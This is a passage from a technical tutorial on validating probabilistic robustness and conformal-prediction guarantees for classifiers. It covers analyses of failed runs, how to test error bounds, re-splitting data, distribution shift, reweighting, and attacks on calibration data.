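The ResNet20 result is stronger evidence. Its maps had three steps, so on average at most three test images should fall below them, but in the worst run eight did. Even if the true probability were exactly at the limit, eight or more would fall below them only about 1% of the time.

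### Five failures in one fold

The adversarially trained feedforward network had 25 runs, with five sampling seeds on each of five folds. Blohm and colleagues report that five of the six exceptions came from one fold, so every run on that fold failed.

The crossed design makes this visible. Each new sampling seed draws a new set of noisy images, so if unlucky noise had caused the failures, they should have been scattered across the folds. If six failures were placed at random among the 25 runs, five would land in the same fold only about once in 1,800 times, so the cause must be something those five runs share. With only one seed per fold, Blohm and colleagues would have seen one or two failures in five runs and could not have ruled out the noise.

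Blohm and colleagues suggest that the fold's held-out images, once noise was added, may have differed from the true distribution, but the fold's one trained network could equally be the cause. The five runs share that network and their test images, so two test images with high confidence and a small radius would be enough to fail all five. The five failures may therefore be repeats of a single event.

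The same five networks passed all their auto_LiRPA runs. Passing doesn't rule out a problem with the networks, because those runs used a tolerance five times as large and the verifier's radii differ from the attack's.

### Five in 180 or 19 in 230

Blohm and colleagues say that something similar happened with ResNet20. They then leave out the two configurations with the most exceptions, which removes 14 exceptions and 36 consistent runs. That leaves 5 exceptions in 180 runs (2.8%), which they describe as close to their δ of 1%. With all configurations included, there are 19 exceptions in 230 runs (8.3%).

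The smaller figure has two problems. The configurations it leaves out were chosen after the results were known. The eight ResNet20 exceptions also can't all come from one bad fold, because a fold has only five runs.

Comparing the tally with δ has a deeper flaw, because they measure different things. δ bounds the probability, over draws of the sample, that the guarantee is false, while the tally counts test results above a limit, and a result can exceed that limit even if the guarantee is true. Nor can δ account for the bad fold. If each of its five failures had a 1% probability independently of the others, the probability of all five would be one in ten billion. Under the theorem's conditions, repeated failures on one fold need another explanation, such as a mismatch between the images or a few test images that count in every run.

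Counting networks is more informative than counting runs. The six feedforward exceptions come from two networks. The other exceptions could come from four to ten networks, so between 6 and 12 of the 40 networks had at least one exception. Without the two ConvBig exceptions, the range is 5 to 10. Even the networks aren't independent, since they share training and test images.

### A million copies of 12,000 images

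The 989,534 images in each PGD run were noisy copies of the 10,000 or 12,000 images in a fold. The guarantee is valid for the population of such copies, but users will run the classifier on new images.

Without the copies, the sample would be far too small for the stated tolerance. Under the paper's formula, 12,000 independent images support an ε of about 0.006 and 10,000 support about 0.007, but the researchers claimed 0.0001. With p_min at 1%, an ε of 0.006 would limit violations among confident images to 61%, which is useless. If the researchers had fixed 20 confidence levels in advance, the zero-violation formula would have given an ε of about 0.0007 from the same 12,000 images, limiting violations to 7%.

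The results themselves show that the copies and the test images were not alike. If they were exchangeable, the ranking argument from split conformal prediction would apply, and with s sampled images the average number of test images below the map would be about

10,000 · |M| / (s + 1)

ResNet20 with standard training should have had 0.03 images below the map on average, but its worst run had eight. ConvBig with adversarial training should have had about one, but its worst run had 44. The two ConvBig exceptions that disappear when the limit is corrected are thus part of the clearest sign of a mismatch. The mismatch also appears in configurations without any exceptions, such as the adversarially trained ResNet20, which should have averaged fewer than half an image below the map but had four in its worst run. The theorem's limits are so loose that a run can pass both checks even when the sample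 is visibly different from the test images.

Noise may be part of the cause. If adding noise to an image lowers the network's confidence more than it lowers the radius, the network will be more confident on clean test images than on noisy copies with the same radius, and some clean images will fall below the map. The researchers could check this without test images by counting how many clean held-out images fall below the map made from their own noisy copies.

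### Testing ε and testing δ

A very small tolerance is hard to test. Suppose the engineer claims that a particular corner of the confidence-radius plane has a probability below 0.0001. If the true probability is exactly 0.0001, a test split of 10,000 images will contain one violation on average, and 37% of such splits will contain none. She would need at least four violations to reject the claim at the 5% level.

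| True probability | Chance of four or more violations in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2% |
| 0.0003 | 35% |
| 0.0005 | 73% |
| 0.001 | 99% |

The guarantee could be wrong by a factor of three and still pass the test about two times in three. A test with no violations shows only that the probability of a violation is below 0.0003, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.0001 would require about 30,000 test images with no violations.

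Testing δ takes repeated runs of the whole recipe. Each run either produces a true guarantee or a false one, so the zero-violation formula applies to runs as it does to images. If five independent runs all produce true guarantees, the failure probability could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%

with 95% confidence. Even 25 clean runs would leave it as high as 11%. To confirm a δ of 1%, she would need 299 independent runs without a failure. Each would need newly collected verification images and enough test images to tell whether its guarantee was true. For the adversarially trained VGG11, the verification alone would take 64 days at the speed of the PAG experiments.

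She can check δ much more easily by simulation. She invents a population with a known violation rate, draws 10,000 verification splits from it, and counts how often her code returns a bound below the known rate. If δ is 5% and this happens in clearly more than 5% of the splits, the code or the formula is wrong. The simulation doesn't test whether real images meet the theorem's conditions.

### Averaging over many re-splits

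A marginal guarantee holds only on average over verification splits, so a single test can't refute it unless the result misses the target by a wide margin. Suppose a certificate with a 5% target, such as the one by Zargarbashi and colleagues, had a false-approval rate of 5.8% after calibration on 300 images. One unlucky calibration set could explain the excess. Averaging over 25 fresh calibration sets of the same size would reduce the standard error to about 0.25 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 5.8% from 5%.

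New data are hard to collect, so researchers usually reshuffle the data they have. Suppose the engineer pools her 1,000 verification images with another 2,000 images and randomly splits the pool into groups of 1,000 and 2,000, repeating the split 1,000 times. Each time, she finds the 100th smallest radius in the group of 1,000 and records the percentage of the other 2,000 images whose radius is at least that large. These percentages should average 90.01%.

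The spread should also have a particular size. The true coverage of a split follows the Beta distribution, and the number of test images that reach the radius is then binomial. Together they give a beta-binomial distribution. Its standard deviation for the observed coverage is

√(0.95² + 0.67²) = 1.16 percentage points

where 0.95 comes from the choice of verification images and 0.67 from having only 2,000 test images. About 95% of the re-splits should therefore show a coverage between 87.7% and 92.2%. A result of 88.5% on one split would be unremarkable.

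Averaging over many re-splits can reveal mistakes too small to detect from a single split. If her code took the 101st smallest radius by mistake, the average coverage would be 89.91%, a tenth of a point too low. After 1,000 re-splits the standard error of the average is 0.04 points, so the discrepancy would begin to show, and after 10,000 it would be obvious.

Shuffling makes the images exchangeable within the pool, so the beta-binomial distribution is correct for any 3,000 distinct radii, including ones she made up. If the classifier is frozen, the check therefore tests only her code and would pass even if the pool looked nothing like the images the classifier will be used on. She can run it on random numbers and leave the test split untouched.

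Yu and colleagues ran 2,000 to 10,000 random splits on each of several tasks. In each task, a system ranked candidate answers to a question and returned the top few. The candidates were text passages, a language model's solutions to math problems, or settings for training a model. Coverage is how often at least one of the returned candidates is acceptable. The guaranteed coverage is k/(n + 1), where k is the rank of the threshold among n calibration scores.

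| Task | Calibration examples | Guaranteed | Observed average | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 40 | 80.49% | 81.58% | 10,000 |
| Math, 1-billion-parameter model | 300 | 80.07% | 80.72% | 10,000 |
| Math, 3-billion-parameter model | 300 | 80.07% | 80.53% | 10,000 |
| Training settings, random order | 100 | 90.10% | 95.22% | 10,000 |
| Training settings, fitted order | 100 | 90.10% | 97.91% | 10,000 |
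| Passages | 40 | 90.24% | 89.85% | 2,000 |
| Math, 1-billion-parameter model | 300 | 90.03% | 90.10% | 2,000 |
| Math, 3-billion-parameter model | 300 | 90.03% | 90.05% | 2,000 |

Only one average falls short of its guarantee, by 0.39 points. Its standard error is about 0.67 points, so chance could easily explain the shortfall. The averages for training settings are much higher than the guarantee because many scores were tied. With the fitted order, the first candidate was acceptable so often that the system returned just one candidate in every split.

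Yu and colleagues used only one test example per split. That is enough to estimate average coverage, but each split gives only a hit or a miss, so their results can't be compared with the beta-binomial spread. If they had used all 100 test problems in each split on the math tasks with an 80% target, coverage should have varied with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, or somewhat less if ties pushed the average up.

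They also point out that splitting a benchmark repeatedly does not create independent new tasks. The passage task still has only 97 questions after 10,000 splits.

The spread can reveal related images if she keeps them on the same side of each split. Suppose the pool consists of X-rays, ten per patient, and all of a patient's X-rays have nearly the same radius. If she shuffles individual X-rays, the results will match the beta-binomial distribution and won't show that the images are related. If she assigns whole patients to each side, 1,000 X-rays carry about as much information as 100 unrelated ones, and the part of the spread that comes from the verification images rises from about 1 point to about 3.

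### When the test finds a violation

Suppose the engineer chose a cutoff of 45 and finds exactly 45 violations among her 2,000 test images. If she raised the bound until it passed, which is the easiest response, she would be quoting a figure she had picked to pass this particular test. A bound of 1.75%, for example, would pass because 45 violations are not quite rare enough to reject it, even though the observed rate on those images is 2.25%.

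Retraining until a classifier passes is no better. If five classifiers each have a true rate of 2.5% and a bound of 1.69%, each has a 22% chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 71%.

She should record the failure, then look for its cause. She can rerun the code on simulated data, search for patients or near-duplicates that appear in more than one split, and measure the failing images with a second oracle. She can also compare the confidence and radius of the verification images with those of the test images. If she finds a bug, she should fix it and recompute the bound from the verification images. Because she used the test images to find the bug, she needs new ones to test the corrected bound independently.

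If a single fold fails, as in the PAG experiments, she can train another network on that fold with a new training seed and verify it several times. If the new network passes, the first one was probably unusual. If it also fails, she should examine the held-out images and the test images that violate the map.

If she finds no cause, she can compute a new bound from the test split, but she would then have no test split left to check it. With 45 violations in 2,000 images, the new bound is 2.9%. She would also have two chances of quoting a false bound, because she would have quoted 1.69% if the test had passed, so the combined failure probability could be as high as 10%. If she plans for this at the start, she can give each bound half of δ, which makes them 1.83% and 3.0%.

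The two sets have violation rates of 1% and 2.25%. If they came from the same distribution, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so she has little reason to assume that they did. Pooling all 3,000 images would give a lower figure, about 2.3%, but it relies on that assumption.

Yu and colleagues show how to limit the damage when researchers have to make a decision after seeing results. They kept their 200 pilot splits separate from the reported ones and stated which analyses they had specified after seeing other results. In the math tasks, a program that compares answers failed to reach a verdict in four cases, even after ten minutes each. They had planned to leave such cases unresolved but then counted those answers as wrong. Because the four answers might have been right, they also recomputed the affected results for every possible combination of right and wrong.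 In the main comparison for the smaller model, the average coverage was 80.72% every time.

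## When the data met in use differ from the held-out data

Suppose all 10,000 of the engineer's images come from one hospital, where 1% of images are violations. A second hospital then adopts the classifier. Its older scanner produces noisier images, and 8% of them are violations. The engineer's verification and test splits will both show a rate near 1% however often she reshuffles her images, because they all come from the first hospital. New training seeds don't help either, since she measures every new classifier on the same hospital's images. A hundred repeats could all give estimates near 1%, an eighth of the second hospital's rate.

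### What a small shift costs

The total variation distance, Λ, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. If D is the distribution of images in use and D′ that of the held-out images, then

Λ = the largest value of |P_D(R) − P_D′(R)| over all events R

Λ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no images in common. If one image in 1,000 comes from a new scanner and the rest still follow the old distribution, Λ is at most 0.001.

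Being a violation is an event, so a bound on the overall violation rate rises by at most Λ. At Λ = 0.001, the engineer's 1.69% becomes 1.79%. The PAG guarantee suffers more because it covers violations among confident images, which may be rare. Blohm and colleagues prove that the limit of ε/p_min becomes

(ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ)

The numerator grows because images in use may be more likely, by up to Λ, to fall in a corner of the confidence-radius plane that was empty in the sample. The denominator shrinks because confident images may be rarer, also by up to Λ. The table uses ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, the settings of their attack experiments.

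| Λ | PAG limit under shift | Limit if the shift counts once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.001 | 12.2% | 11% |
| 0.002 | 26% | 21% |
| 0.005 | None (over 100%) | 51% |

The last column gives a slightly tighter bound, (ε + Λ)/p_min, which is valid because the two changes can't both happen in full. If fragile confident images became more common by Λ while confident images as a whole became rarer by Λ, robust confident images would have to become rarer by 2Λ, which the definition of Λ rules out. Even this bound is useless once Λ reaches 0.0099.

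The engineer can make the guarantee less sensitive by giving up claims about the highest confidence levels. With p_min at 5%, a Λ of 0.001 gives a limit of 2.2% instead of 12.2%.

### Can Λ be estimated?

The formula needs an upper limit on Λ, but a lower limit is much easier to get. If a program guesses which of two equally large samples each new example came from, with accuracy a, then Λ is at least 2a − 1. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test on news text. A linear classifier using only common words told two standard parts of one collection apart with 64% accuracy, and told one of those parts from another agency's news with 69% accuracy. If the samples were equally large, Λ was at least 0.28 in the first case and 0.38 in the second. Both values are far above the point where the PAG limit exceeds 100%.

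If a classifier can't tell the samples apart, Λ may still be large, because a better classifier might succeed. Λ can also be large because of differences that hardly matter. For example, adding faint noise to an image, as in the PAG experiments, produces pixel values between the usual 256 brightness levels. Unless these values are rounded back to those levels, Λ between clean and noisy images is 1, however faint the noise.

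Only radius and confidence matter for the guarantee. Blohm and colleagues prove that the distance between the two distributions in the confidence-radius plane is never larger than Λ, and it may be much smaller. Their argument needs only the differences between the distributions for corners and confidence levels, which the engineer can estimate from unlabeled images. But to estimate the distribution of confidence alone to within 0.001 everywhere, with 95% probability, she would need about 1.8 million images from use, by a standard inequality. With only 989,534 images from use, she could compute a new PAG guarantee that doesn't involve Λ.

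Λ is therefore more useful for working out how large a shift could be before the guarantee fails. It also helps when she knows what causes the shift, such as a change in the share of images from a new scanner.

### Attackers who choose their inputs

Suppose an attacker changes a randomly drawn image by at most r. The engineer's oracle has already searched for such changes around every verification image, so her bound covers this attacker, apart from any flips the oracle misses. However, the radius from the PAG map depends on the confidence of the original image, and she sees only the altered one. The attacker may have raised its confidence, and the theorem doesn't cover a radius looked up from the altered image's confidence.

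Her bounds don't cover an attacker who also chooses which image to alter, because the chosen images are not drawn the same way as the held-out ones. If the violation rate is 1%, an attacker with access to the classifier and 300 ordinary images has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. At a rate of one in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 images. An attacker who finds a violation can submit it repeatedly, so that every submission is a violation and Λ is close to 1.

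If at most one upload in 1,000 comes from such attackers, the overall violation rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. The damage could still be large, since a forger may need only one document to get through. Running a formal verifier on each image as it arrives gives better protection, because a proof about one image holds no matter who chose it.

### Same questions, different settings

A guarantee can also fail when the inputs haven't changed. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) studied eight small language models that choose among fixed answers. They used split conformal prediction to give each question a set of answers that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. They tested 12 settings, combining four temperatures (which control how evenly a model spreads its probabilities) with three kinds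 of quantization (how coarsely the computer stores the model's numbers).

The table gives average coverage across the models when they ran at the lowest temperature and the coarsest quantization. The last two columns show coverage with thresholds calibrated at the other 11 settings.

| Benchmark | Calibrated at the same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
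| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth benchmark, MobileActions, the average effects were within a few points of the target. All results are averages over three random splits. More splits would not have revealed the problem, because calibrating and testing at the same settings gave the right coverage.

The method's score, which is one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, helps explain the drop. At a high temperature the probabilities are fairly even, so few scores are extreme and the threshold is moderate. At a low temperature, a model that is wrong may give the correct answer almost no probability, and the set then leaves it out. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule for predicting the size of the effect, and some mismatches raised coverage instead.

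Pooling calibration data from all 12 settings gave only 68.6% on MMLU-Pro. Computing a threshold for each setting and using the largest restored the target in nearly all cases, but made the answer sets larger. This works only for settings listed in advance. Likewise, if a colleague compresses the engineer's classifier to run on a phone, she has to measure the compressed version.

### Calibrating on another model's answers

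Conformal factuality is a method for removing false claims from a language model's answers. It splits each answer into claims, scores them and deletes those that score below a threshold. The threshold is set using calibration data so that, with a chosen probability, all the remaining claims are true. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on smaller open models in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrating with either 50 examples from the same model or 50 examples written by GPT-4 and annotated by humans.

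With the GPT-4 examples, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was significant on mathematics problems. Some ways of scoring claims still met the target with one model, but they deleted many more true claims and did not meet it consistently with other models. The source of the text may not be the only cause, because people labeled the GPT-4 claims and a language model labeled the others. Even without any shift, true coverage varies by about 4 points between calibration sets of 50 examples when the target is 90%.

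In a second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. Factuality fell sharply as the share of false claims rose. Also adding false claims to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target if their share was at least as high as in the test data. But many more answers were then empty, and an empty answer counts as factual.

### Calibrating under attack

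In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) attacked the calibration images as well as the test images. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for a vision transformer with a 90% coverage target. The calibration attack could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The column headings give the strength of the test attack.

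| Attack during training | Coverage at 2 levels | At 8 levels | At 14 levels | Labels per set at 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| 4 levels | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.4 |
| 8 levels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7 |
| 12 levels | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 |
| 16 levels | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.5 |

Without adversarial training, coverage falls slowly as the attack strengthens, but the sets contain eight of the ten labels, so they are of little use. Adversarial training makes the sets much smaller. In the last two rows, however, coverage is lowest under the weakest attack. Qian and Xing describe their results as agreeing with their theory, but the theory has coverage falling as the test attack gets stronger.

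A likely reason is that Qian and Xing used a one-step attack in both training and testing. A network can learn to resist that attack at the strength it trained on without becoming robust in general. An attacker allowed 14 levels is free to use only 2, so calibrating against a strong attack doesn't guarantee coverage against weaker ones. They did not try calibrating on clean images, so their results don't show how much coverage an ordinary threshold would lose.

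### The dispute over random splits

Language researchers usually shared a single standard split instead of using random ones. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) retrained six programs that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They reproduced the published ranking on the standard split of a collection of Wall Street Journal articles, then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits. The Stanford tagger was supposed to be better than another program called LAPOS, but it was significantly better on only one of the 20. On a re-annotated version of the text, it was worse on 14. Gorman and Bedrick recommended adding repeated random splits to such comparisons.

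Accuracy was also slightly higher on random splits, probably because sentences from one article could end up in both the training and test sets. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" appears 15 times in a single training article and once in the test set. Shuffling the sentences makes such differences much less likely.

Søgaard and colleagues found that random splits overstated performance on all seven language tasks they tested, compared with new samples of text that users would expect a system to handle. For most tasks, they measured how much of a simple baseline's error the system removed. For word labeling, this fell from 96.2% on random splits to 92.7% on the new sample. For detecting whether someone had swapped two words in a sentence, it fell from 80.8% to 45.0%. The choice of test data could also change which system ranked higher. Removing one layer of the word labeler lowered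 its result on random splits to 95.2% but raised its result on new text to 93.0%.

Deliberately hard splits gave closer estimates, but some were still too optimistic. Training on short sentences and testing on long ones overestimated performance on five tasks. Testing on a cluster of similar examples and training on the rest did so on four. Søgaard and colleagues therefore prefer several independently collected test sets, with these biased splits as the next best choice.

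The new samples may not have been the same kind of data. The largest gap came from sentences in Project Gutenberg, which has mostly old, out-of-copyright books, while the system had trained on modern ones. Still, users do apply systems to text like that.

The two papers are about different claims. Repeated random splits show whether one program's lead over another depends on a lucky split, but not how either program will do on text from elsewhere. Dhar and colleagues, who include Søgaard, conclude that the choice of split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

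### Splitting by time, source or group

The engineer can make her test split resemble use in several ways. She can split by time, using the most recent images for the test and earlier ones for training and verification. If the violation rate rises from the verification split to the test split, it may keep rising. She can also split by source, reserving all images from one hospital or scanner for the test. Splitting by patient or document, which she should do anyway to prevent leaks, tests the classifier on new members of the same population.

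These splits don't restore the theorem's conditions. One held-out hospital is a sample of one, however many images it supplies. With ten hospitals that supplied no training data, she can treat hospitals as she treated training seeds. If a new hospital is exchangeable with the ten, the chance that it has a higher violation rate than all of them is at most 1/11. If the hospitals are drawn independently, she can say with 95% confidence only that at most 26% of hospitals would have a higher violation rate than the worst of her ten.

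Adversarial splits are better for stress-testing a classifier than for forecasting its accuracy. *Splytters* (2026) presents a software library with 31 ways to split data and demonstrates it on an artificial dataset shaped like two crescents. The same type of classifier was 98% accurate on a random split and between 59% and 91% accurate on five adversarial ones. We can't infer from that range what accuracy to expect in use.

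### Weighting the held-out images

If the engineer knows how the mix of images will change, she can correct for it. Suppose that 900 of her 1,000 verification images come from scanner A, with four violations, and 100 from scanner B, with six. In use, half of the images will come from each. The observed rate of 1% then becomes

0.5 × 4/900 + 0.5 × 6/100 = 3.2%

This amounts to weighting each image by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability in use divided by its probability in the held-out data. The weights here are 0.56 for scanner A and 5 for scanner B. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) applies such weights to the ranked scores in conformal prediction, and the marginal guarantee then holds for the new mix.

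*KMM-CP* (2026) sets out two conditions for reweighting. The relation between inputs and labels must stay the same, and the calibration data must cover every kind of input that occurs in use. Søgaard and colleagues doubt that reweighting can predict performance on new text. The first condition is easier to meet for robustness radii, because a radius depends only on the image and the frozen classifier, not on a label. The second condition still matters. If scanner B had supplied no verification images, reweighting images from other scanners could not make up for their absence.

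She also needs to know the weights, which she can learn from data, according to *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024). One way is to train a classifier to tell unlabeled images met in use from held-out ones and convert its probabilities into weights, but errors in the weights weaken the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but the distribution of images within each class stays the same. Under label shift, she needs only one weight per class.

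Weighting also leaves her with less information. By a common rule of thumb, the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is about 360 for her 1,000 images. If she instead computes a binomial bound for each scanner, using half of δ each time, and averages the two bounds, she gets a bound of 6.9% for the new mix.

Rare images with large weights are a particular problem for split-conditional guarantees. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 everywhere else. A bound that scales with the largest weight effectively makes the calibration set 21 times smaller, whereas the rule of thumb would reduce it by less than a quarter. The paper develops split-conditional guarantees for weighted data, including a version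 for estimated weights.

If the second hospital will share some images, the engineer can compute a new bound from them alone, without weights. She doesn't need labels to measure the radii. With 299 images, she should find about 24 violations, which would give a bound of about 11%.
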